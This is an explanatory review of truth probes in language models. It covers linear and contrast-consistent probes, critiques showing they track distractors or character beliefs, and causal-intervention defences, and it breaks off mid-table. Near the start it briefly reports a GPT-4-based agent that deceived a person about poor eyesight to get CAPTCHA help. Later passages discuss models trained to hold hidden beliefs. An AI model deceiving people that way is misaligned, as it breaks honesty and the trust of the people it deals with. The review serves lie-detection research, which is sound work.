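# Classification accuracy and causal intervention as tests of truth probes in language models

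## What is a truth probe, and how is it scored?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and labels the sentence the model is processing as true or false. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and what they write doesn't always reflect the information they hold. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard reasons. A model that learns to imitate people also picks up their misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce whatever looks right to the raters. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) adds a starker case, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to help it with a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The agent had already written in its working notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. Truth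 probes are meant for cases without such notes to expose the lie.

Researchers can test a probe in two ways. They can measure how often its classifications are correct, or they can alter the model's internal state along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change. Most of the early work measured accuracy, so that comes first.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using information from the positions before it. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) centres its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in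 each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, and researchers have to choose which of them to probe.

Researchers usually take activations from the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark chose the token and layer by copying individual activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, then looking for where this pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose the full stop at the end of the statement, at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

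A linear probe holds one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product, and then compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's weights were (0.8, 0.4, −0.6). The dot product is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. With a threshold of zero the verdict is "true". Another statement with the activation (−1, 1, 2) gets −0.8 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6, so "false". To turn the sum into a probability, the probe applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

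$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is an adjustable offset. The probe outputs about 0.71 and 0.17 for the two statements. We can also picture the weights as an arrow in the space of possible activations, called the truth direction. The dot product measures how far along this arrow an activation lies.

Probes are also used to study properties other than truth. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. For truth, more complex classifiers don't seem to help much. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares linear truth probes with small neural networks and finds the linear ones more accurate, with scores peaking in the middle layers of every model tested.

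### Three ways to find the direction

Logistic regression needs statements with labels, $y = 1$ for true and $y = 0$ for false. It adjusts the weights to make the labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\sum_i \big( y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \big)$$

The result is a direction that is good at sorting statements like the ones in the training set.

Difference in means also needs labels, but there is nothing to optimize. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

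$$\theta_{mm} = \mu_{true} - \mu_{false}$$

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Its direction can be quite different from the one logistic regression finds. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Truth shifts the first number by $t$, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an unrelated property, such as the sentence's formality, shifts both numbers by $f$. Every activation is then $(t+f, f)$. Over many statements $f$ averages out, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth shifts the activations. Logistic regression instead tends toward (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels $f$ and leaves $t$. This direction classifies statements better. For example, a true statement with $f = -3$ has the activation (−2, −3), which the difference in means scores as negative and therefore misclassifies,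 while (1, −1) scores it at +1. Marks and Tegmark therefore correct their probe for such interference, by multiplying by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, when the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, and leave it uncorrected otherwise.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two meanings of "the truth direction". The first is the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, which is what accuracy tests. The second is the direction in which an activation must be moved for the model to treat a false statement as true, which is the one to use in an intervention. The two coincide only if truth is uncorrelated with every other feature in the data.

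Contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' method, trains a probe without labels. This is useful because labels can only come from what people know, or think they know. CCS starts from contrast pairs. The researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and nobody has to say which. The researcher runs both through the model and records an activation for each, $x^+$ for "Yes" and $x^-$ for "No".

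The two activations differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, namely the last word. A normalization step is there to remove this. From every "Yes" activation one subtracts the average "Yes" activation, and from every "No" activation the average "No" activation:

$$\tilde{x}^+ = x^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{x}^- = x^- - \mu^-$$

(Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, though they consider this inessential.) A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

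$$L = \underbrace{\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could trivially satisfy this term alone by assigning 0.5 to everything. The confidence term discourages this by penalizing the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is low.

Suppose the probe gives $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is their sum, 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would be perfectly consistent, but its loss would be 0.25. To get one answer per question, Burns and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" with one minus the probability of "No". In this example the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes.

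Swapping the numbers, so that $p^+ = 0.2$ and $p^- = 0.9$, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the averaged prediction to 0.15, so the answer becomes no. The loss therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to score the predictions both ways round and kept the higher accuracy. This means that the evaluation uses labels even though the training doesn't, and that a score can never fall below 50%. They also sketch a way to identify the groups without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group it falls into is the "false" one. This works only if the model can handle conjunctions.

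Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later pointed out, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that the CCS loss has an unmotivated downward bias. The pair (0.8, 0.1) is the mirror image of (0.9, 0.2), yet the first has a loss of 0.02 and the second 0.05. Their corrected version also counts a probability near one as confident, and gives both pairs a loss of 0.02. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each term of the loss alone, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The confidence term reached 100% accuracy on simple number comparisons and 81% on film reviews, while the consistency term reached 66% and 60%. The consistency term still did worse when they ruled out the trivial solution by other means. They traced the difference to a side effect of the confidence term, which pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This fits poorly with the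 idea behind CCS, because the consistency term is the one that encodes something about the logic of truth.

### Held-out statements and new kinds of statement

The basic score is accuracy on held-out data. The researcher sets aside some of the statements before training (40% in Burns and colleagues' experiments, 20% in Marks and Tegmark's) and then measures the share that the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%. Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked true statement higher than a randomly picked false one. Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

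Testing a probe on held-out statements guards against memorization of the training examples but not much else, because those statements share the training set's topic and sentence pattern. A harder test trains the probe on one kind of statement and scores it on another. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and got nearly perfect held-out scores from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of such sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero. A probe with no useful signal would score 0.5, while a score near zero means that the probe almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this can happen if a probe's direction tracks whether the city and the country are closely associated, since a close association goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. In the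 middle layers, probes trained on the plain sentences classified the negated ones well.

Transfer scores need a baseline just as held-out scores do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supplies one for Marks and Tegmark's probes by training a classifier on the wording of the statements alone, with no access to the model. When the training statements compare two numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") and the test statements translate Spanish words, this classifier scores 0.49, which is chance. The probes score 0.97 in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model, which vocabulary can't easily explain. But a probe trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scores 0.07 in the smaller model, another reversal, and 0.55 in the larger one, barely above chance. Transfer evidently depends heavily on whether the training set includes statements together with their opposites, and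 Marks and Tegmark found that adding the opposites improved transfer in general. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites past failures on negation as its reason for prioritizing transfer over held-out performance.

### What Burns and colleagues claimed for CCS

Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a way to find the knowledge represented in a model, as distinct from its output. They tested it on six models and ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, covering sentiment, topic, common sense and reading comprehension. The main comparison was with zero-shot answering, which means prompting the model with the question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. "Calibrated" in the table means that they shifted the cut-off so that each answer came up half the time. The averages leave out one model, T0, whose training had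 included nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread across prompt wordings (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression, with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat the model's own answers by four points on average and depended about half as much on how the question was phrased. The gain was nearly 13 points for T5 but negative for RoBERTa, and the labelled probe was far more accurate throughout. When Schouten and Bloem reran CCS on LLaMA-2, its accuracy varied by dataset, from about 100% on number comparisons to 54% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

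A four-point gain in accuracy would not by itself support claims of latent knowledge, so Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS stayed accurate when a model was prompted to answer wrongly. They put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would continue the pattern. For one model, UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result looks most like a model retaining knowledge while its output becomes less accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the prefix had little effect on most of the other models. Burns and colleagues also note that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the strangeness of the text may have caused the drop. The transfer result seems sturdier. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged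 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

Burns and colleagues also remarked that truth seems to be a salient feature of the activations. CCS sometimes did well when trained on a single contrast pair, and a much cruder method that doesn't use consistency came close to matching it, with 70.1% accuracy. That method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the questions along it. They took these results as an encouraging sign that truth is easy to find. But the results also leave open that CCS finds whatever is easy to find, and a year later Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss just as well as knowledge does.

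### Decoded, used, believed

Three claims about a successful probe are easy to confuse. The weakest is that truth can be decoded from the activations, meaning that a classifier can use a statement's activation to classify the statement as true or false. Good accuracy on suitable test data establishes this claim, which concerns what information the activations contain.

Belinkov's review explains why a probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses that information. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part once the activations have been extracted. Networks can carry information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial tasks where some property of the input was noise with respect to the task, yet probes could still recover that property well above chance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,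 a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still ask researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the model, either by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or by ablation, which removes the component of the activations along the direction.

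The strongest claim is that the probe decodes the model's belief, a state that represents how things are and that the model relies on across tasks. Whether language models have such states is an open question, and even a direction that the model demonstrably uses might represent something else. Marks and Tegmark, who did both kinds of test, concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Farquhar and colleagues raise the possibility that a probe instead picks up the opinion of some character in the text.

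## Why does high accuracy not show that a probe has found knowledge?

A probe can classify statements correctly by tracking a feature that merely correlates with truth in the data. Any classifier trained on labels carries this risk, and the usual remedy is to find the correlation and break it. Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS also sometimes finds the wrong feature. Its loss requires a logical property that a model's knowledge should have and that few other features seemed likely to share, but they proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy this requirement.

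### Putting an arbitrary feature into the loss

Pick any yes/no property of questions, for example whether the question mentions an animal. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and imagine a probe with these outputs:

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

Substituting them into the CCS loss gives

$$\text{consistency: } \big(h - (1 - (1-h))\big)^2 = (h-h)^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence: } \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

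The confidence term vanishes because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac12\big(h + 1 - (1-h)\big) = h$, so the probe's answer to each question is the value of the arbitrary property. "Are cats mammals?" mentions an animal, so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. "Is Paris in France?" doesn't mention one, so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1, which is wrong. The loss is zero in both cases. This is Theorem 1, and the proof works for any such property.

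A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. Theorem 2 covers the values in between, using the corrected version of the loss. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The second probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p wherever the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), which moves the averaged prediction from 0.85 to 0.15 and leaves the loss at 0.02.

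The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could compute them from the activations, or that training would find them. If a model has no direction that lets a linear probe sort questions by whether they mention animals, CCS can't find one. Farquhar and colleagues say that which probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the model. Supervised learning also allows bad solutions, since many different classifiers fit any finite set of labelled examples, so their existence doesn't by itself discredit CCS. The theorems do undermine Burns and colleagues' suggestion that few features besides knowledge would satisfy the CCS loss. The case for CCS now has to rest on evidence that training tends to find knowledge.

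Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. For any claim $A$, the probabilities of $A$ and not-$A$ sum to one. This holds whether $A$ is "this sentence is true" or "this sentence is true and commonly believed". They add that requiring the other probability axioms would exclude some alternatives but would not come close to isolating truth.

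### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues inserted distracting features into the text. They tested Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top-principal-component method and with k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds.

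The first experiment used film reviews, each followed by a sentence calling the review positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Both members of a contrast pair got the same word. CCS, the principal-component classifier and the k-means classifier all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50% for Chinchilla when the words were added. The principal-component and k-means classifiers sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, and many runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The runs differed only in their starting weights, so those weights determined which distinction CCS found.

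The effect was not universal. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, the two simpler methods still found the right answers in Chinchilla, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the distraction than the other models. The information about sentiment was also still present. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the film-review experiment with Mistral-7B, and a labelled probe reached 94% accuracy while CCS reached 53%.

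Real datasets rarely contain irrelevant words like "banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. It ended with her opinion of the review, either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", which the researchers chose at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but several were necessary in T5-FLAN-XXL.

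Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that the probe had found Alice's belief in place of the model's. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the final answer, and the probe might only register whether the two words match. When the final answer is "positive", a match means that Alice said "positive", so a word-matching probe would also predict her opinion perfectly. Accuracy can't distinguish between these two explanations, and whether an intervention could is a separate question.

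The third experiment removed this shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company", and showed her labelling the topics of a few texts correctly except when the topic was a company. The experiment tested whether a probe would classify a new text about a company correctly or as Alice would. Almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer on companies but did relatively well on other topics. The two simpler methods remained accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL showed no comparable effect, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three other models. This experiment most closely addresses the worry that probes pick up the beliefs of simulated characters, but its evidence is the weakest of the three.

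The fourth experiment changed only the instructions given with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Asking the model to interpret the questions literally and avoid popular myths made the unsupervised probes noticeably more accurate on Chinchilla, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. The other two models showed no systematic pattern. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording, and that nobody has a principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

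Laurito and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral-7B with a different set of deceptive claims. CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. They interpret the change as a difference in the knowledge itself, as though the prompt made the model simulate a better-informed speaker. But a probe trained on labels scored 81% under all three prompts, which fits better with the information being equally available each time and the prompt changing how prominent it was.

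### Why normalization leaves the distractor in place

In the random-word experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability. That would violate consistency and produce a high loss. CCS must therefore have found something else that lets it sort the pairs by word.

The explanation is a feature that combines the added word with the answer. Let $a$ be +1 if the answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let $b$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the model represents $a$, $b$ and their product $ab$ as three separate numbers. The product is −1 when exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present, which is what logicians call the exclusive-or of the two. Normalization subtracts the average "positive" activation, (1, 0, 0), from every "positive" text, and the average "negative" activation, (−1, 0, 0),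 from every "negative" one:

| Answer and added word | Before: $(a, b, ab)$ | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative, Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive, Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Subtracting the average removes the first number, as intended, but leaves the third unchanged because it already averages to zero within each answer. A probe based on the third number gives opposite verdicts on the two texts in every pair. It selects "positive" whenever the word is "Banana" and "negative" whenever it is "Shed". It therefore satisfies both terms of the loss. This is the probe constructed in Theorem 1, with the added word as the arbitrary property.

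Extending this normalization to remove every feature that combines the answer with something else would also remove truth, because truth is such a feature. Whether "the sentiment is positive" is true of a review depends on whether that answer matches the review's sentiment.

It is less clear why a model should represent such an exclusive-or for arbitrary words. The experimenters discussed this with Sam Marks, whose earlier work with Tegmark supplied many of the true/false datasets in this field. They suggested that keeping the exclusive-or as its own direction lets later layers compute any yes/no function of two features by simple weighting. They didn't claim that models always do this. Laurito and colleagues cite later observations by Marks as evidence that such directions occur.

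They also explain why CCS prefers whichever of these features is most prominent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. The pairs therefore tend to differ a lot along a direction with a low CCS loss, as they do along the top principal component. This fits with Farquhar and colleagues' fifth experiment, in which the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

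Cluster normalization, Laurito and colleagues' remedy, first averages the two activations in each pair. In the table above, the answer and the exclusive-or cancel out, leaving (0, 1, 0) for "Banana" and (0, −1, 0) for "Shed". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by what remains prominent in these averages, and each group is normalized separately. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the same third number, so subtracting the average removes it. Truth remains because it varies within the group.

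On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. (Alice's opinion was less of a distraction here than in the original experiment. Most CCS probes fell to chance on the reviews, but only a few predicted her view.) The accuracy of the principal-component method rose from 51% to 81% with random words and hardly changed with Alice's opinion.

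Cluster normalization can remove distractors that stay the same within a pair, but not features that switch with the answer, because averaging the pair cancels those features before the clustering begins. Common belief is such a feature, because if most people would answer "Yes", the "Yes" text is commonly believed and the "No" text isn't. The beliefs of a character the model is simulating also switch with the answer. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge, and the method made no difference in their test of prompt wording.

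### Random probes and the word "not"

Chance is a misleading yardstick for CCS. Fabien Roger, whose baseline Farquhar and colleagues adopted, scored linear probes with random weights that he had not trained at all, and found accuracies well above 50%. Part of the reason is that the evaluation keeps the better of the two ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to the groups. The other part is geometric. Suppose the differences between paired activations form two tight, well-separated clusters, one for each correct answer. Almost any direction through the space will then separate them to some degree, because only a direction exactly perpendicular to the line between the clusters carries no information. Trained CCS probes still beat random ones, but the gap between them, which is smaller than the gap between CCS and 50%, is the part that training can take credit for. (Roger also found many distinct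 accurate directions in the same activations, which matters for interventions.)

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain statements paired with their negations, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the fourth-last layer, the average loss was 0.003, yet the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.99 and negated statements 0.01. It had apparently learned to detect negation, which normalization should have prevented. This may be because the probes they report on were small neural networks, which can separate two groups of activations even when the groups have the same average. A linear probe can't do this as easily, so the result is stronger evidence about the loss than about CCS as Burns and colleagues ran it.

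Probes trained with labels did badly on negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann followed a design by Azaria and Mitchell, in which small neural networks learn from statements about several topics and then classify statements about a topic they haven't seen. On scientific facts, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that matches truth in the original datasets but not in slightly more general ones.

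### What labels fix, and what they don't

Neither theorem applies to probes trained with labels. For example, a classifier that sorts reviews by whether the word "Banana" appears has a low CCS loss but scores badly against sentiment labels. However, labels don't show what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues point out that researchers have no well-defined procedure for establishing this, as distinct from what people know or think the model knows. Even correct labels would be hard to get for a system that knows things people don't.

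Levinstein and Herrmann add that researchers need reliable labels, which limits them to statements whose truth is uncontroversial. On such statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or acceptable to the scientific community. Harder examples would separate these properties from truth, but people can't label those examples with confidence. If some labels reflect a shared mistake, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

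An obvious remedy is to add training examples in which truth doesn't correlate with the features that usually accompany it. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, trained on statements together with their negations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this remedy works. They collected answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and checked whether eight existing linear probes could tell these answers from the correct ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

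Most probes did reasonably well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every correct one with a neutral prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In a second version, the researchers placed both answers after the role-play prompt. They also built three datasets in which the false answer has some other feature that the true answer lacks. In one, the false answer is the more probable continuation. In another, it matches what the character privately believes. In the third, only the false answer follows an instruction. For example, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

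The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight probes and the new one that von Klinski and colleagues propose. As before, 0.5 is chance, and a score near zero means the probe's ranking is reversed.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Same prompt | Probable vs. true | Character's belief vs. true | Compliant vs. true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements and their negations, in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
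| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe in the first row was trained on both statements and their negations, and it does well on most of these tests. It still ranks "[11]" above "(13)", because its training data had no examples in which the true answer differed from the instructed one. The new probe was trained on similar statements plus questions for which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, and adding those questions reverses the result on compliance.

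This is good evidence that better training data makes better probes. But researchers have to think of a confounding feature before they can break its link with truth, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many remain. One of their own results supports this, since the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests on the model Gemma 4 but then scored 0.17 on role-play answers with the same prompt. They also dropped every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the facts. This ensures that the models had the relevant knowledge, but it also prevents the test from distinguishing a probe for what the assistant believes from one for what is true, or for what experts accept.

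One way around the labelling problem is to train models to hold known false or hidden beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the source of the probe of the same name, did this with 13 models and verified the beliefs using the reasoning the models write before answering. Probes that worked on models instructed to lie were much less accurate on these 13 models. A method that reads the written reasoning stayed at 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

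### How much does transfer show?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that probes fail on negation because some models lack a consistent truth direction, not because the probes are flawed. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference with the stronger models.

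They also tested whether the probes might be creating the pattern themselves by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. In the trained model, probes transferred from simple statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though often less well for "or".

"Succeeded" here means an AUROC above 0.5, which is a very low bar for calling a direction consistent. The two studies also differ in which layers they probed, not only in which models they used. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of a 60-layer model, while Bao and colleagues picked the layer that best separated true from false statements, usually the 12th or 13th. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe can fail on negated statements at one layer of a model but not at another, so the choice of layer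 may explain part of the disagreement.

If a probe's accuracy transfers consistently across logical forms, that rules out many explanations other than truth. A probe that detects the word "not", or a close association between a city and a country, won't keep ranking statements correctly across negations and conjunctions. Common belief is harder to rule out, because if people generally accept two statements, they will usually accept the two joined by "and" and reject the negation of either. Consistent transfer therefore makes it more plausible that a probe tracks something like truth, but this could be truth itself, consensus or the view of the assistant character.

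CCS is still in use, although none of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested uses it. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies an extended version to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure whether their activations separate harmful statements from safe ones. One of the paper's scores is higher when the probe accepts both a harmful statement and its safe counterpart, or rejects both. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the safe statement and 0.88 for the harmful one, the score is about 0.77. With probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14, it is 0.20.

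A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Models that had separated the statements well then scored worse, which suggests that the probe was responding to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word. But harmful statements also tend to be insulting and socially unacceptable, and negating them changes that too, so a probe that detects social acceptability could pass the same control.

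## What do defenders of truth probes reply?

The critics' results all concern how well a probe sorts statements. A defender can grant them and reply that sorting was the wrong test, and that what counts is whether altering the probed feature changes the model's answers. Step by step, the reply goes like this:

1. A probe's accuracy shows only that the feature it reads correlates with truth.
2. If the feature merely correlated with truth, altering it inside the model would not change the model's answers about what is true.
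3. Altering the activations along the truth direction does change those answers.
4. Therefore the model represents truth along that direction.

The critics can accept premise 1, since their own case depends on it, and experiments can test premise 3. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, where "merely correlated" can mean two things. It can mean that the feature is present in the activations but no later layer uses it, in which case altering it should not change the model's answers. It can also mean that later layers use a feature other than truth, such as how widely people believe a statement. If a model answers "TRUE" to whatever is widely believed, altering its representation of what is widely believed will change its answers, and premise 2 is false. A change in the answers therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the model uses whatever feature lies along the direction.

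### Does anyone think accuracy is beside the point?

The strong form of the reply is that only intervention matters. If intervening on a probe's direction changes the model's answers, it doesn't matter that the probe fails on sentences containing "not". The weak form is that a truth probe should classify many kinds of statement correctly, and intervening on its direction should also change what the model says about them.

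Marks and Tegmark, the main defenders, hold the weak form, and no named author seems to hold the strong one. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann's result on negation as a sign that earlier probes may have found something other than truth. In response, they test whether their own probes' accuracy and causal effect carry over to new kinds of statement.

Marks and Tegmark needed accuracy to rule out an obvious rival explanation, that their probes detect probable text. In their plain sentences about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. In the negated sentences the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that classifies both sets correctly can't be relying on probability alone. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that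 ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable.

Yet steering along the direction from the nonfactual text changed the model's answers considerably. A supporter of the strong form would have to call this a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark treat it as a baseline for the real truth directions to beat. They suggest the steering worked because they ran the interventions on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but they list its effectiveness as an open question.

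Defenders come closest to the strong form when they compare ways of finding a direction. Difference in means, logistic regression and CCS classify the translations about equally well, but Marks and Tegmark favour difference in means because steering along its direction usually has the largest effect. They use the causal test to choose between probes that have already passed on accuracy.

The strong form also needs labels, because an experimenter has to know which statements are false to measure whether an intervention makes a model treat them as true.

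### Other holders of the weak form

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had already applied premise 1 to CCS, writing that it was unclear whether the directions CCS finds are causal or merely correlated with the model's processing of truth. In their own experiment, they trained a separate probe on each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. They then intervened on the heads with the most accurate probes, shifting the activations there while the model answered questions from TruthfulQA.

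They scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, so that a model couldn't score well by always declining to comment. The table gives the scores for each direction at the strength at which it performed best.

| Direction of the shift | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|
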